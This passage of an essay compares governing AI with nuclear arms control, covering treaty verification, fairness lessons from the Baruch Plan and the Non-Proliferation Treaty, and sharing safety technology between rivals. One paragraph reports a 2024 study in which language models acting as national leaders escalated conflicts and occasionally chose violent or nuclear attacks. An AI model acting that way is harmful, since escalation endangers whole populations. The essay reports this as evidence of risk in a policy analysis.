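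Baker, whose 2023 study is among those Hatz reviews, thinks verifying AI agreements might become about as hard as verifying successful nuclear agreements was, if governments concentrate on chips and develop the methods in advance. That seems plausible for the largest training runs. But developing the methods may take a long time, as it did for the seismologists who wanted to monitor nuclear tests. Governments would also have to let foreigners into buildings that hold valuable commercial and perhaps military secrets.

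A treaty that limited what models can do would be harder still to verify. Fujimoto and Benz compare the problem with that of telling apart two Soviet missiles, the SS-20 and the SS-25, which looked identical from the outside. A 1987 treaty banned only the SS-20. Because the two carried different arrangements of warheads, specialists built a detector that could distinguish them by the neutrons the warheads emitted, without opening the missiles. No instrument can yet show, to every expert's satisfaction, that an AI model will not do something dangerous.

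### Which nuclear lessons apply

Hatz argues that nuclear history can be useful even where AI differs greatly from nuclear weapons. Theories of deterrence give analysts precise terms for describing how the two rivalries differ. Failed policies serve as warnings, and the bold proposals of the 1940s make it easier to discuss equally bold ones for AI.

The most useful warnings are about fairness. Boudreaux and colleagues, whose work Hatz summarises, conclude that the Soviet Union rejected the Baruch Plan because it seemed designed to preserve American dominance. They contrast the plan with the 1968 Non-Proliferation Treaty, which became possible once the superpowers were vulnerable to each other and both wanted to keep the bomb from other countries. On this reasoning, China would be unlikely to accept a limit on training that took effect while American companies were ahead, unless it also believed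 that more powerful models endangered China. The *Qiushi* essay is therefore more important for diplomacy than its uncertain origins might suggest.

Nuclear institutions transfer less well to AI. Most of the studies that discuss a nuclear-style agency for AI also stress its limits, because software is hard to monitor, private companies do much of the work, and the technology changes faster than international bodies do. Controlling a scarce physical input is more promising, with chips taking the place of uranium. Hatz's conclusion that the comparison is valuable calls for some caution, because she selected studies that set out to draw lessons from nuclear history, and scholars who thought the comparison useless had little reason to write such a study. The studies also consist largely of proposals, which no two rival governments have yet tried.

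### Sharing safety technology with a rival

Even governments that both want safer AI may find it hard to help each other. The political scientist Jeffrey Ding studied American cooperation on nuclear safety with the Soviet Union, Russia and China, including failed attempts. According to Hatz, Ding's 2024 study found that the complexity of the technology and how much the countries trusted each other were both important. Sharing the more complex technologies required close technical cooperation, which could expose each side's secrets.

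Locks on nuclear weapons illustrate Ding's argument. The basic idea, that a weapon should not work without a code, is easy to explain. But an engineer who helps a rival fit an advanced lock must learn how the rival's weapon works, and the rival may fear that the lock contains a hidden way to disable the weapon. The argument also helps explain why the Soviet Union could admit American seismologists in 1986, when the two governments still distrusted each other. Seismometers measured ground motion and revealed little about how the bombs worked.

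AI safety includes both simple and complex technologies. American and Chinese officials could exchange written procedures for testing models at fairly low risk. But a full set of test results would show what a country's best models can do, and monitoring equipment inside a data centre might reveal much more. Former American officials told Chow that the talks would give Washington valuable insight into China's advances and vulnerabilities. That prospect may help to win support in Washington for the talks, but it also gives Chinese officials a reason to say little. Three days before the Shenzhen meeting, the United States announced tighter limits on China's access to chips, which is very unlikely to have increased trust.

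Fujimoto and Benz, who work at an American government laboratory, argue that arms control has made nuclear rivalry safer but that its methods cannot yet deal with AI. They think AI researchers must take a leading role in solving this problem, together with specialists in arms control diplomacy. Part of their evidence comes from simulations in which language models played the leaders of rival countries. In a 2024 study, all five models escalated conflicts, and in rare cases some chose violent or nuclear attacks. Those models are now old, and no government has said it would let a language model make such a choice, so the results are better evidence of a danger than of how a treaty should prevent it.

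Their case for joint work is stronger. AI researchers know which measurements a developer could fake, while diplomats know what a rival might accept. Fujimoto and Benz accept that it may be too early for formal limits on military AI. They point to Cold War confidence-building measures, which reduced risk through openness and cooperation instead of agreed arms cuts. The incident channel could become a measure of this kind. Researchers from both countries could draft the list of events to report without seeing inside each other's data centres.
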